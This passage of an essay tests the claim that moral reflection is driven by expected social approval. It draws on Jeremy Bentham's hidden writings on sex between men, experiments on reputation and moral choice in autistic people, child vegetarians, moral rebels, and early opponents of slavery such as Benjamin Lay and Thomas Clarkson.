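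That left disgust as a reason to punish. Bentham granted that people who hate the thought of the act suffer real pain, and even take real pleasure in seeing offenders punished, and that both count in favour of punishment. But he thought the hatred was only a prejudice, which people could lose once they saw it had no basis. And if hatred were a good enough reason to punish, a majority could punish anyone it disliked. A Protestant who wanted to burn sodomites because they were odious couldn't consistently condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews. Bentham also argued that the hatred was already a severe punishment, so the law didn't need to add another.

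These replies are good, but they don't settle the matter on his own principle. If the prejudice persisted and millions of people each felt a little disgust, a strict count of pleasures and pains might still favour punishment. Bentham nevertheless decided against the majority.

Bentham also argued that the law against homosexual acts did harm by helping blackmailers. Most crimes leave some physical evidence, such as missing goods or a wound, but a blackmailer making this accusation needed only to have been alone with his victim for a few moments.

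The LessWrong objector says Bentham concluded that there is nothing morally wrong with homosexuality. But his 1785 essay is about punishment, and in it he calls the practice an "abomination" and a "miserable taste". He also wasn't writing about gay relationships in the modern sense, since he thought that the desire came mostly from keeping boys away from girls, and that men lost interest in any particular boy after a few years. *Jeremy Bentham on adult-child sex and infanticide* discusses how far his principle would have left adults unpunished for sex with adolescents, and whether this makes his defence of sex between men problematic.

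His writings of the mid-1810s, including the essays "Of Sexual Irregularities" and "Sextus", are much closer to what the objector describes. According to the bookselling site AbeBooks, Bentham now treated sexual gratification as the purest form of pleasure and offered Greece and Rome as alternative models of sexual morality. He also objected to eighteenth-century writers' hostile portrayals of homosexuals. Wildy, another bookseller, adds that he wanted religion, law and public opinion to stop penalising any consensual sex, at least in private. He had also read Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply, and now saw it as an advantage that homosexual sex produced no children.

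### Why he kept quiet

In March 1779 Bentham wrote to the secretary of a Swiss society that was offering a prize for the best penal code. He asked whether entrants should state their full opinions on "crimes of impurity". He said he had written down his own for his private satisfaction but was unsure whether to show them to anyone else.

Crompton quotes notes in which Bentham worried about discussing the subject at all, knowing that readers might accuse him of being homosexual. According to the essay, a man's reputation suffered "equal ruin" whether people thought he had committed the act or was merely inclined to it. The New Republic's *Homophobia in England, 19th-century* describes how this hostility drove even William Beckford, the richest man in England, into exile.

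Bentham left the later writings unpublished too. Schofield (2014), who directs the project that edits Bentham's works, explains that Bentham believed they would have ruined his reputation. They belonged to a broader attack on religion, and he published one part of it, *Not Paul, But Jesus*, in 1823. He used the pseudonym Gamaliel Smith and still held back the writings on sex. He may also have been protecting his plans for legal reform, since ministers would have been less willing to take advice on prisons from a man known for defending sodomy.

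So Bentham did anticipate how people would react, probably quite accurately, and he chose what to print accordingly. If he had chosen his beliefs the same way, it would have been easier to agree with Montesquieu that the practice weakens men. Montesquieu was famous and his argument was respectable, so nobody would have thought less of Bentham for finding it convincing.

Bentham's view of animals is weaker evidence, because he could expect some people to like it. Humphrey Primatt, an English clergyman, had published a book against cruelty to animals in 1776. He too argued that a white man has no right to tyrannise over a black man because of his colour, and that a man has no more right to torment a beast because of its shape. Primatt appealed to God's mercy and Bentham to utility, but a reader who liked one book might well have liked the other. *Bentham on the Moral and Legal Status of Animals*,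 a dissertation, describes how ideas about animals were changing in Bentham's day, and finds that he wrote about animals in four places, including a letter to a newspaper. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, during Bentham's lifetime.

Bentham was also fond of animals, and kept a cat called the Reverend Dr John Langborn. People who like animals can be upset by cruelty to them without having a theory or an admiring audience. Sympathy explains much less about his 1785 essay on homosexuality, in which he mostly wrote as though the men he was defending disgusted him.

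### Reasoning from a principle he already held

Bentham adopted the principle of promoting the greatest happiness well before he reached his conclusions about animals and homosexuality. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Jeremy Bentham: A Snapshot* says that he discovered it in 1768, at the age of twenty, in an essay by Joseph Priestley. He therefore got the principle from someone else, as most people do, but readers can draw conclusions from an idea that its author never drew.

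If he was reasoning from this principle, the unpublished papers should show him applying it even where the result was inconvenient, and mostly they do. He dismissed what he called the most popular argument on his own side, that punishing the act publicises it and so encourages it. He pointed out that in Greece and Rome the practice had been common before anyone punished it and had become rarer since. Someone who only wanted to win would have used the argument anyway. He also gave full weight to women's possible losses and admitted that other people's disgust counted against his position.

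The later writings fit this explanation too. In 1785 Bentham used public hatred as a reason for the law to hold back. But by his own principle, people should give up the hatred if it was a baseless prejudice that caused great pain, and thirty years later he said so. The change made his views more consistent, and it can hardly have been a response to public opinion, because England hanged fifty men for sodomy between 1805 and 1832.

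Bentham was not always consistent. He demanded evidence that sex between men was weakening, but accepted physicians' claim that masturbation was far worse for the health, while admitting that the reason was "not clear". (He opposed punishing masturbation because nobody would ever be caught.) In the *Introduction* he had told legislators to ignore the penalties of public opinion when deciding how severely to punish, but in the essay he argued that those penalties made legal punishment unnecessary. At that point he does seem to be collecting arguments for something he already believed.

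It is harder to tell whether Bentham was reasoning because a conflict bothered him. The essay opens with what looks like a clear description of value dissonance. "I have been tormenting myself for years", he writes, in search of a good enough reason to punish such acts so harshly. He says he tried to agree with everyone else and failed. But this is also a good way to open an essay for hostile readers, and people often misreport how they came to their views.

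An episode from his youth is more convincing, because it has nothing to do with either conclusion. At Oxford, Bentham had to sign the Thirty-nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, despite his scruples about them. Lucas and Sheeran (2006) report in *Asperger's Syndrome and the Eccentricity and Genius of Jeremy Bentham* that he resented this for the rest of his life. Many other students signed without believing every word, and presumably forgot about it. However, John Stuart Mill, who knew Bentham well, was struck that Bentham's writings never recognised conscience as a separate motive, a strange omission for someone tormented by inner conflicts.

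Perhaps Bentham just wanted to be thorough. He had set out to classify every possible offence, so he couldn't leave out sodomy. Someone with this motive might reach unpopular conclusions without being troubled by contradictions. This would still count against the social account, but it wouldn't support the trait the objector proposed.

### Predecessors, friends and admirers not yet born

Bentham cited Montesquieu and Voltaire mainly to refute them on whether sex between men did any harm, which is evidence that he didn't simply take his conclusion from the Enlightenment writers he admired. He did accept their view that the practice came from keeping the sexes apart. He also took the rule that punishment is unjust while a milder remedy remains untried from the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria. All three made the subject easier to discuss, but they condemned the act. Voltaire wrote about the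 same Swiss competition in 1777 and still favoured a moderate punishment. In the 1780s an edition of Voltaire's works added a note in favour of legalising consensual sex between men, but Bentham probably hadn't seen it when he wrote his essay. The note still shows that someone else with similar reading could reach the same conclusion.

Claude Adrien Helvétius, a French philosopher who died in 1771 and whom Bentham greatly admired, is a better candidate for an idol who would have approved of the essay. In it Bentham repeats Helvétius's remark that if someone were born with a new source of enjoyment, the rest of us would hunt him out of the world as a monster. But Bentham used the remark to explain why moralists hate pleasure, after he had examined the alleged harms, and nothing in the essay suggests that he chose his conclusion to please Helvétius.

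Bentham's living friends might also have approved. If their approval drew him to the conclusion, we would expect him to have shown them drafts, or at least to have known that they agreed. His brother Samuel did write from Hamburg in 1779 that he had sent Bentham a book on sodomy. In 1786 Bentham reminded his friend George Wilson of an old maxim, that interest on loans should be free, like love and religion. So Wilson had heard the general idea, and may have liked it. But Bentham called the maxim his own, and by the time of Samuel's letter he had already written down his opinions and was wondering whether he could show them to anyone.

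Bentham doesn't seem to have taken his position in the essay just because he enjoyed disagreeing with everyone. He certainly enjoyed parts of the essay, such as the roasting monks, and in his notes he wonders why nobody has ever declared it unnatural to scratch an itch with the wrong finger. But he would have needed an audience to be thought shocking, and he made sure he didn't have one. If he had wanted only to feel superior in private, he should have taken the unconventional side fairly regularly. Instead, he accepted what the doctors said about masturbation, and he planned to make adultery a crime, which it wasn't in England.

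Posterity is the most plausible audience. Bentham had his body preserved and displayed after his death to inspire people. In a passage that Lucas and Sheeran quote, he called himself "the most ambitious of the ambitious" and aspired to an empire over the whole human race "at all future time". If he was writing for future admirers, we would expect him to keep the papers safe, and he did keep the essay for nearly fifty years. But we would also expect him to write it for people who would agree with him.

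In 1785 Bentham seems to have been writing for a hostile contemporary. He kept assuring this reader that he found the practice disgusting, and he hoped nobody would think he wanted to encourage it for the sake of population. Future admirers would not have needed these assurances. If he feigned the disgust, he was trying to calm a reader who might ruin him, but he still didn't soften his conclusion. If the disgust was real, he reached the conclusion in spite of his own feelings as well. Either way, hope of posthumous fame better explains why he kept the essay than what he wrote in it. He could also only guess what posterity would think.

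Bentham also feared that people would suspect him of defending himself, and we can't rule out that he was. He once fell in love with a woman in Lord Shelburne's household, but in the essay he warns judges that a man's interest in women is no evidence that he isn't interested in men.

### The Asperger's conjecture

Lucas and Sheeran, who both worked in forensic psychiatry, suggest that Bentham had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism without delayed language. If he did, he might have been less inclined than most people to imagine how others would react, and so freer to follow an argument. They rely heavily on portraits by the essayist William Hazlitt and by Mill. Hazlitt wrote that Bentham took no more notice of the people around him than of summer flies. Mill wrote that Bentham couldn't enter into other minds, and that he was self-reliant and needed no support from other people's opinions.

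The diagnosis is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. It requires signs from early childhood, and the most definite one Lucas and Sheeran found was that Bentham was a shy boy with few companions his own age. Hazlitt's and Mill's accounts of him may also be unreliable. Hazlitt had been Bentham's tenant and had fallen behind on the rent. Mill met Bentham only in Bentham's old age, and wrote his essay when he disliked Bentham most.

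Some of the evidence suggests that Bentham did not have Asperger's. At twelve he wrote home imagining how his little brother would exult when he came back, and what questions he must be asking in the meantime. Lucas and Sheeran mention this letter, but reply that we don't know whether he had guessed right. They add that intelligent people with Asperger's can learn to read minds much as others learn a foreign language. That may be true, but then signs of oddness count for the diagnosis while signs of ordinary social understanding hardly count against it. Daily Nous' *Bentham Being Tested For Autism* reported a plan to look for evidence of autism in DNA from his preserved remains. Genes can only make autism more or less likely, so even a clear result would leave a lot of doubt.

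The diagnosis wouldn't explain the unpublished papers well anyway. Bentham cared so much about what people thought of him that he hid his writings on sex for half a century. He is also said to have broken with his devoted friend and translator Etienne Dumont because Dumont had compared his dinners unfavourably with those at Lansdowne House. Expected disapproval may have had little effect on his conclusions, but he noticed it and minded it. Experiments with living autistic people are a better test of whether caring less about reputation changes moral choices.

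### What Bentham's case can settle

According to the strong social claim, the reactions people expect always determine what they conclude on reflection. Bentham expected nearly everyone to condemn his view of sex between men, and he was frightened enough to hide it, but he held it for decades and made it more radical. Defenders of the claim can still propose that the audience he cared about was Helvétius, Wilson or posterity. But they would have to show that Bentham had some idea of what that audience thought before he reached his conclusion, and that its approval determined what he concluded. The surviving papers contain very little evidence of this. Unless more is found, such as an early letter in which Wilson argues for legalisation and Bentham is won over, the strong claim is probably false.

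A defender could also object that Bentham's values never changed, because he believed in happiness in both 1768 and 1815 and merely worked out what followed from that. This is partly right, but the claim that reflection is social was supposed to cover people who decide that something they condemned is acceptable, like the dog owner who reconsiders eating pork. Bentham seems to have made that kind of change in the 1770s. By the 1810s he was defending sexual liberty as a good thing, which is hard to describe as just a calculation about punishment.

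Bentham's example doesn't affect the weak claim that most reflection is social. The objector chose him because he was remarkable, so his case can't show how many people are like him. We also tend to remember dissenters whose views we have come to share. Nobody on LessWrong cited Bentham's defence of torture as an example of a man seeing further than his society, although he reasoned about torture in much the same way, and Beccaria and Blackstone both condemned it. In an 1804 manuscript, he argued that it is right to torture a prisoner who knows where a hundred innocent people are about to be tortured, if that is the only way to save them.

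But hidden dissent is easy to miss. We know of Bentham's only because he wrote it down and his papers survived. A shopkeeper who reached the same conclusion in 1785 would have had good reason not to write it down.

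## Moral choices by people less moved by reputation

Bentham cared a great deal about his reputation, so his case doesn't show how people choose when they care less. If expected approval is most of what makes people want to be honest or kind, as the social account holds, people who get less pleasure from approval should have weaker values. Their values might also be more conventional, since someone with no wish to impress anybody would have little reason to look for norms other than the local ones.

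It is hard to test directly how people form their values, because values form over years and most experiments last a few hours. But some people seem to care less about approval than most, and others hold moral views that the people closest to them don't share.

### Giving to charity in front of a witness

Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and interact. Most people give more to charity when someone is watching. In *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011) tested whether autistic adults do too. They compared ten autistic adults with eleven non-autistic adults. The groups' average ages were 29 and 30, according to NEJM Clinician.

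The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* describes the procedure. Each participant got $45 and used a computer to answer 50 requests to give some of it to UNICEF. One request might cost the participant $16 and bring the charity only $4, while another might cost $4 and bring it $16. The researchers would carry out only one answer, chosen at random. Participants went through the requests once alone and once in front of an observer, who supposedly had to record their choices because of a computer error.

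The non-autistic adults accepted more requests when the observer was there, and those who had given least when alone changed most. The autistic adults gave no more, and if anything slightly less. Both groups did better on a test of attention when observed, so the autistic adults must have noticed the observer.

The amounts people gave when alone matter more for the social account. The autistic adults gave only slightly less than the others. If reputation were the main reason for generosity, a group that cared much less about it should have given much less. Defenders of the account could reply that people who give in private are imagining approval, or learned to give from parents who praised them for it. The experiment did not test either explanation, only how people respond to a stranger in the room.

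Ralph Adolphs, who led the research, said in a Caltech press release that thinking about what others think of us "seems to be completely lacking" in autistic people. Ten people are too few to support such a strong claim. With groups this small, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so the autistic adults could have responded a little to the observer without the experiment detecting it.

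A later experiment with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults, *Reputation management* (2013), gives a further reason for doubt. Again, the autistic adults did not give more to charity when observed. But half of the participants could also give money to the observer, who could later give something back. Both groups gave the observer more when he or she was watching, although the autistic adults' increase was smaller. So the autistic adults could take their reputation into account, and apparently did so less because they expected less in return.

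The results for children are also mixed. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012) asked children to rate some pictures, and the experimenter then said she had drawn one of them. Non-autistic children raised their ratings in front of her, and autistic children didn't. But in *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, being watched had no effect on non-autistic children and led autistic children to give an anonymous recipient fewer points. When their reputation was more openly at risk, some but not all autistic children protected it, and as a group they did not differ from non-autistic children.

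Some autistic people may worry about others' opinions more than most people do. According to the review *Audience effects*, about 30 per cent of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which tends to make people more sensitive to being watched. The experimental results are averages, so they may not fit an individual autistic person.

### Turning down money from a bad cause

Giving to UNICEF is generous, but few people would think it wrong to keep the money. In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Hu, Pereira and colleagues (2021) also gave participants a chance to profit from something those participants disapproved of. They recruited 20 autistic people and 28 others in Brazil, aged 14 to 25.

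Half of the offers would cost the participant 1 to 8 reais and give a children's charity 4 to 32. The other half would pay the participant 1 to 8 reais but also send money to "No Dogs and Cats", an organisation that aimed to clean up the streets by exterminating stray animals. Participants made half of their choices in private and the other half while a person they had met beforehand watched from the control room. Again, only one choice, picked at random, would count.

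The non-autistic participants were slightly more likely to make the moral choice when the witness was watching, with odds about 16 per cent higher. The autistic participants' choices did not change significantly. They rejected more than 85 per cent of the offers that would have paid both them and the exterminators. In private, they refused these offers clearly more often than the non-autistic participants did. The groups did not differ significantly on the offers to help the children's charity.

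This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the social account. The people who responded less to a witness were more willing to give up money for a moral reason when nobody seemed to be watching. After the task, the autistic participants rated how much they liked the organisation at an average of 0.0 out of 10, and the others at 0.3. The autistic participants' choices therefore fitted their stated attitudes better. We might see this if the conflict between taking the money and hating the cause bothered them more, but Hu and colleagues didn't ask whether it did.

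Hu and colleagues consider another explanation, that autistic people tend to be rigid and may simply have stuck to one response. They doubt that rigidity fully explains the result, because the same participants were fairly flexible about the children's charity and accepted about 60 per cent of those offers. This isn't decisive, since a rigid person could still be flexible about charity. "Never take money from people who kill dogs" is an easy rule to follow every time, but hardly anyone has a rule of giving to charity whatever it costs. A person could also have learned the rule about dogs from parents who approved when he kept it.

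The website NeuroClastic objects that the study treats a refusal to support a bad cause as a defect. The objection seems fair, because the experiment gives no reason to think that the refusals were mistakes. One could equally ask why the other participants took money from an organisation they strongly disliked.

The result is still weak evidence. The behavioural analysis included only 19 autistic participants, and the private choices were hidden from the witness but not from the researchers. The victims were also dogs and cats, and an offer to profit from harming people might have produced a smaller difference between the groups, or none. In *Reduced social preferences in autism*, autistic adults gave less often, and in smaller amounts, to charities that help people than to charities for animals, the environment or mental health. Pictures and descriptions of people in need also influenced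 them less than they influenced the other participants.

### What autistic people say they value

Questionnaires cover more values and more people. In *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) asked people how relevant 30 considerations were to deciding whether something is right or wrong. In their larger study, 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults answered online. After adjusting for age, gender and politics, they found that the autistic adults gave less weight to loyalty, authority and purity, by about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. The autistic adults gave as much weight as the non-autistic adults to care for others, and slightly more to fairness.

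So their values were somewhat less conventional, if respect for authority and loyalty to one's group count as conventional, but not weaker in general. The social account may therefore be right about some values and wrong about others. For example, expected approval might do much more to sustain loyalty than to sustain concern about harm.

Loustau and colleagues suggest two explanations of their own. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, or may dislike ambiguity. Cruelty has an obvious victim, but it is often hard to say what is wrong with disloyalty or impurity. If the second explanation is right, the pattern has little to do with reputation.

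The study also relied on what people said about themselves, and some of the online participants identified as autistic without a diagnosis. People who rate fairness highly may not behave more fairly. In a game described in *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?*, autistic children at first offered their partner 36 per cent of the stickers and other children 31 per cent, not a significant difference. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* cites several studies in which autistic people played such games much as others did.

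A similar average can hide large differences between individuals. Many autistic people have alexithymia, difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, autistic adults made much the same choices as others in dilemmas about harming someone to prevent greater harm. But autistic and alexithymic traits had opposite effects on people's answers, partly because of differences in how much concern they felt for others. For a similar reason, Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015) matched their autistic and non-autistic groups for alexithymia in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*. A diagnosis alone therefore tells us little about how someone reasons morally, and this would apply to Bentham even if the conjecture that he was autistic were correct.

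### Children who give up meat by themselves

Hardly anyone in the Brazilian experiment would have faced criticism for refusing to fund the killing of strays, but a child who stops eating meat in a family that eats it goes against the people she depends on most. In *Children Who Choose Not to Eat Meat*, Hussar and Harris (2010) interviewed 16 such children in the United States, aged 6 to 10, and compared them with 16 children from vegetarian families and 16 who ate meat.

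The interviewer asked each child why they didn't eat a particular kind of meat. All 16 children who had decided for themselves not to eat meat mentioned the death or suffering of animals, as did only seven of the children from vegetarian families. None of the meat eaters mentioned it. They talked about taste and health instead.

The children who had chosen for themselves not to eat meat were generally tolerant of others who ate it. They thought it was bad to steal a quarter or push a classmate, but fine for a child in a story to eat a roast beef sandwich. In a second study, with 55 children, they said it would be very bad to eat meat themselves, and just as bad for someone who had given it up for the animals' sake to do so. They had no objection to someone eating meat who had never decided to give it up. Anderson (2006) describes Alejandra, a ten-year-old in Hussar's research, who found it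 strange that a pig could be turned into a thin slice of pink meat. She thought eating it was wrong for her, though not for everyone.

This position is odd for anyone with a strong drive towards consistency. If it is wrong to eat a sausage because a pig suffered, it should be wrong whoever eats it. Another child said that animals have a right to live, and a pig presumably has that right whether or not the person eating it has promised to avoid meat. Hussar and Harris think the children were judging whether people kept their commitments, which would make their answers more coherent. But that doesn't explain why the animals' suffering mattered so much more in the children's own choice than in their judgments of other people's.

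The children may have been tolerant to avoid a quarrel with their parents. Hussar and Harris reply that children from vegetarian families, who had no meat-eating parents to protect, were equally tolerant. But those children probably had friends who ate meat, so tact could still explain their tolerance.

The study also contains signs of social influence. The children from vegetarian families judged themselves even more harshly than they judged a committed vegetarian in a story, and Hussar and Harris suggest they may have expected their families to condemn them. The children who had chosen for themselves said they had never seen how farmers raise and slaughter animals. They had heard about it from other people, mainly other children.

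Those other children supplied information and may have supplied approval too. The researchers also found the vegetarian children by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest people they know, so the study may have included an unusual number of children with vegetarian friends. Parents who serve meat may also be proud of a child who refuses it. The interviews covered the children's reasons and judgments, not how their parents and friends had reacted. It would be useful to know what happens to a child's conviction when her only vegetarian friend moves away.

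### Moral rebels

Psychologists use the term "moral rebels" for people who refuse on principle to take part in something wrong. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) examines how others react to them. In one experiment, participants who had agreed to give a speech against their own opinions disliked someone who had refused on principle. Uninvolved people preferred the rebel to someone who had obeyed.

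In another of the experiments, described in *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), participants saw a line-up of burglary suspects in which the evidence pointed to the only African American. They then learned about a supposed earlier participant who had called the task offensive and refused to choose anyone. Participants who had only watched the task preferred this rebel to someone who had accused the Black suspect. Those who had just made the accusation themselves disliked the rebel, apparently because they assumed the rebel would dislike them. Their hostility was weaker if they had first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

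This supports part of the social account. The participants would never have to face the rebel, yet imagining that person's disapproval seems to have made them dislike someone they might otherwise have admired. The refusal may also have reminded them that they had acted against their own values, and affirming their worth could have eased that discomfort too. Either way, they were rating how much they liked the rebel, and may still have thought that refusing was right.

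We can learn little from the experiments about what makes someone rebel, because the rebels were part of the set-up. A real rebel may still care about approval. She might expect the people beside her to resent her and outsiders to admire her, and care more about the outsiders. Asch's students who never gave in to the group could also have cared about the opinion of someone outside the room. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) point out that research on moral objection at work is divided, and that some of it suggests an objector can win colleagues' approval by reaffirming values the group already shares.

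### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and a willingness to manipulate others. People with strong psychopathic traits are usually described as caring little about the harm they do, and little about others' approval except when it is useful. The social account would predict this, because if approval makes people value kindness, those who don't want approval for its own sake shouldn't value kindness either.

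The evidence on autism suggests that a weaker concern for approval can't fully explain the lack of moral concern in psychopathy. On average, autistic participants changed their behaviour less in front of an observer, but they still gave to charity and objected to harm. Something else must be missing in psychopathy, and the obvious candidate is sympathy, in the sense of being troubled by another creature's suffering.

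The comparison has weaknesses. Psychopathy also involves impulsiveness and other traits that could affect moral behaviour. Some people with psychopathic traits are very keen to be admired, so it isn't certain that they care less about approval than autistic people do. Caring somewhat less about approval may also have quite different effects from not caring at all.

Brain scans don't resolve the matter. *Neural correlates of moral and non-moral emotion in female psychopathy* found that when women looked at moral pictures, those with higher psychopathy scores had less activity in the right temporoparietal junction, an area involved in thinking about other people's minds. An earlier study of men found no such link. Hu and colleagues found that activity in the same area distinguished less clearly between the good and bad causes in their autistic participants. The studies of women and of autistic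 people measured different things, but unusual activity in this area evidently doesn't predict whether a person will be callous or scrupulous.

### Sympathy as a third source of values

Sympathy is social because it responds to what others feel, but it doesn't require any thought about what they think of us. Someone who hurts a stranger by accident may be upset because the stranger is in pain, or because the stranger will think her careless. If she is just as upset when the stranger will never find out who did it, her distress probably isn't about his opinion of her. Animals are a useful case because a pig in a slaughterhouse has no opinion of the dog owner's character. Other people may have one, which is why the vegetarian children's friends matter.

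Because sympathy exists, Byrnes's claim that people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from approval is harder to accept without measurements. Sympathy doesn't refute him, since he already counts it among the main influences on moral reasoning. But it belongs to s, a person's existing values and temperament, so it could change her mind without any change in r, the reactions she expects.

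Sympathy also fills a gap in the rival account, because a wish for consistency doesn't give a person any values to start with. If the dog owner felt nothing for any animal, she could treat dogs and pigs alike by eating both, without any conflict. She faces a conflict because she loves her dog. Sympathy may also help explain why some people resolve the conflict by giving up pork instead of deciding that pigs feel nothing. If the thought of a frightened pig already upsets them, they will find that conclusion hard to believe.

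Consistency can extend a person's moral concern further than sympathy would. People feel most for creatures they can see and get to know, so a woman who has never met a pig may feel very little for one. She could still conclude that its suffering matters because she can find no relevant difference between it and her dog. The vegetarian children seem to have had sympathy without much of this reasoning, since they were horrified at the thought of eating animals themselves but didn't mind when others did.

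Other people's reactions may still influence whom we sympathise with. In Byrnes's own theory, the brain responds differently to friends and enemies, and a child whose family laughs at her for crying over a lobster may learn to stop. The social account could then explain why we sympathise with some creatures and not others, even if it can't explain why we feel sympathy at all. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to measure children's sympathy for an animal before the children know how their families regard it, then measure it again after the children first see that animal served at a family dinner.

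## Individual reasoning and social pressure in the turn against slavery

*Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) reports that for most of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at all regarded it as a fact of life that nobody could change. Yet on 24 February 1807, the House of Commons voted 283 to 16 to end it (CEME, *William Wilberforce*, 2024). Few of the people who changed their minds are likely to have worked out the case against slavery by themselves. But a handful had opposed it when almost everyone around them accepted it, and their reasons may have been quite different from those of the people who joined them later.

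A moral view can spread from those who first held it to many others with very little independent reasoning. John Newton, who had captained slave ships, was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton may have reasoned quite sincerely once others raised the subject, but nobody would have raised it if everyone had waited as he did.

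The objector on LessWrong compared the growth of values to the history of science. The comparison holds only if at least some early opponents of slavery reached their view without expecting approval for it, and their arguments or evidence affected whether that view spread.

Enslaved people had objected to slavery all along, without having to resolve a conflict among their values. The puzzle is why free people with nothing to gain came to agree with them.

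### Benjamin Lay and the Philadelphia Quakers

Benjamin Lay (1681–1759), a British Quaker, turned passionately against slavery after a journey to Barbados, according to Abolition Seminar. He then took his campaign to Pennsylvania, where many of the richest Quakers owned slaves. In his 1737 book, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, Lay accused slave-keepers of having abandoned their religion and of "Pretending to lay claim to the Pure & Holy Christian Religion", as reprinted in Quaker Theology. He was telling them, in effect, that their conduct conflicted with values they already professed.

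The Quaker overseers refused to publish Benjamin Lay's book. Benjamin Franklin printed it but left his own name off the title page. In 1738 Lay went to the annual session of Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' regional governing body, in Burlington, New Jersey. He stood up and warned that God would shed the blood of those who enslaved their fellow creatures. He then ran a sword through a hollowed-out book containing a hidden pouch of red berry juice. According to Quaker Universalist Voice, the juice flowed over some of the people sitting near him. The Quakers expelled him. By the time he died, four Quaker groups had done so and others had carried him out of their meetings, according to Reading Religion's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*.

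Lay clearly didn't conclude that slavery was wrong because he expected other Quakers to approve. His wife Sarah shared his views (Resolute Reader, 2024), but she died in 1735, and he campaigned for more than twenty years after that. His friend Franklin owned slaves himself.

That leaves God, whose approval must have mattered to Lay more than anyone's. Believing he had it probably helped him bear being thrown out of meetings. But the slaveholders he was shouting at worshipped the same God and read the same Bible, and most of them didn't think either condemned them. So Lay must have had some other reason for believing God was on his side.

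Benjamin Lay may have been unusually sensitive to conflicts between principle and conduct. He told Quakers to have nothing to do with slavery in any form. According to Friends Journal's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, he also defended animals, became a vegetarian and made his own clothes. But he had seen slavery in Barbados, and sympathy for the people he saw there could have convinced him, without any reasoning, that it was wrong. In that case, a drive for consistency would better explain how far he took this conviction than how he formed it.

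Benjamin Lay wasn't the first Quaker to object to slavery. Four men in Germantown, near Philadelphia, had signed a protest against it in 1688. Quakers also didn't have to be natural rebels to share Lay's view. Bryn Mawr College's *Benjamin Lay* contrasts him with John Woolman, who took care never to criticise other Quakers publicly or spitefully and submitted everything he published to the Quaker editors. In 1758 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting agreed to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. Woolman's tact probably helped, and Lay's twenty years of protest may have made the subject hard to avoid, but nobody can say how much either man contributed.

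### Clarkson's prize essay

Thomas Clarkson began studying slavery for a Latin essay prize. In 1785 Peter Peckard, the vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, set the question "Is it lawful to make slaves of others against their will?" Clarkson, a young graduate, later said he entered for the honour of winning. He knew little about slavery and had to read up on it quickly. One of his main sources was a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker from Philadelphia.

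The social account explains the essay's conclusion fairly well. St John's College, Cambridge's *Slavery and Abolition* notes that Peckard had already preached against slavery in the university church, so an ambitious entrant could guess which answer would please him. Clarkson also argued within the terms of the question. He divided slavery into voluntary and involuntary, and the University of Hull's *Thomas Clarkson and voluntary enslavement* explains that his voluntary slaves included people who had committed an offence knowing that slavery was the punishment. Someone who hated slavery in every form would have been unlikely to make that concession.

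He won, read the essay aloud in Cambridge, and set off for London on horseback, often getting down to walk. He later wrote that he had tried to persuade himself the essay couldn't be true, but the more he thought about his sources, the more he believed them. Near Wades Mill in Hertfordshire he sat down by the roadside and concluded that if the essay was true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end", as FEE quotes him.

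This looks very much like value dissonance. Clarkson's beliefs no longer contradicted one another, but they conflicted with going home and doing nothing. He first tried the easy solution, which was to deny the facts, much as meat eaters play down cows' mental abilities, but it failed because he had just spent weeks checking the evidence. A desire for Peckard's approval doesn't explain his distress, since he already had the prize and nobody expected him to do anything more.

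There are two reasons to be careful with Clarkson's story. He published it in 1808, after Parliament had abolished the slave trade, when a moment of conversion made a fitting start to the history of a successful campaign. He may also still have been ambitious after winning the Cambridge essay prize, and might have enjoyed being known as the person who ended the trade, though he could have found easier ways to be admired.

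If Clarkson's account is broadly accurate, other people influenced him at every stage except the one that matters most here, his decision to act. Peckard chose the essay topic and rewarded the answer, and Benezet and others supplied the facts. Their influence explains why he believed the slave trade was wrong, but not why he was unable to hold that belief without acting on it, when other entrants had presumably read some of the same books.

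He soon found others who shared the thought. The London printer James Phillips, a Quaker, published the essay in English in 1786. On 22 May 1787, twelve men met at Phillips's printing shop in the City of London to found the committee that led the campaign (Coffey, 2006, *The abolition of the slave trade*). Nine of the twelve were Quakers.

### Anderson's case against moral argument

In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that people correct their moral views by thinking harder. In her view, we improve our moral principles by trying them out in practice, and we are more likely to correct our biases when everyone affected can take part. Her main example is the abolition of slavery.

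She starts from the idea that moral principles are rules everybody could agree to live by. The people with the time and standing to debate those rules are usually the ones who benefit from them, and they can be wrong about everyone else without realising it. American slaveholders wrote many volumes claiming that their slaves were contented and better off than workers in the North, and many of them sincerely believed it.

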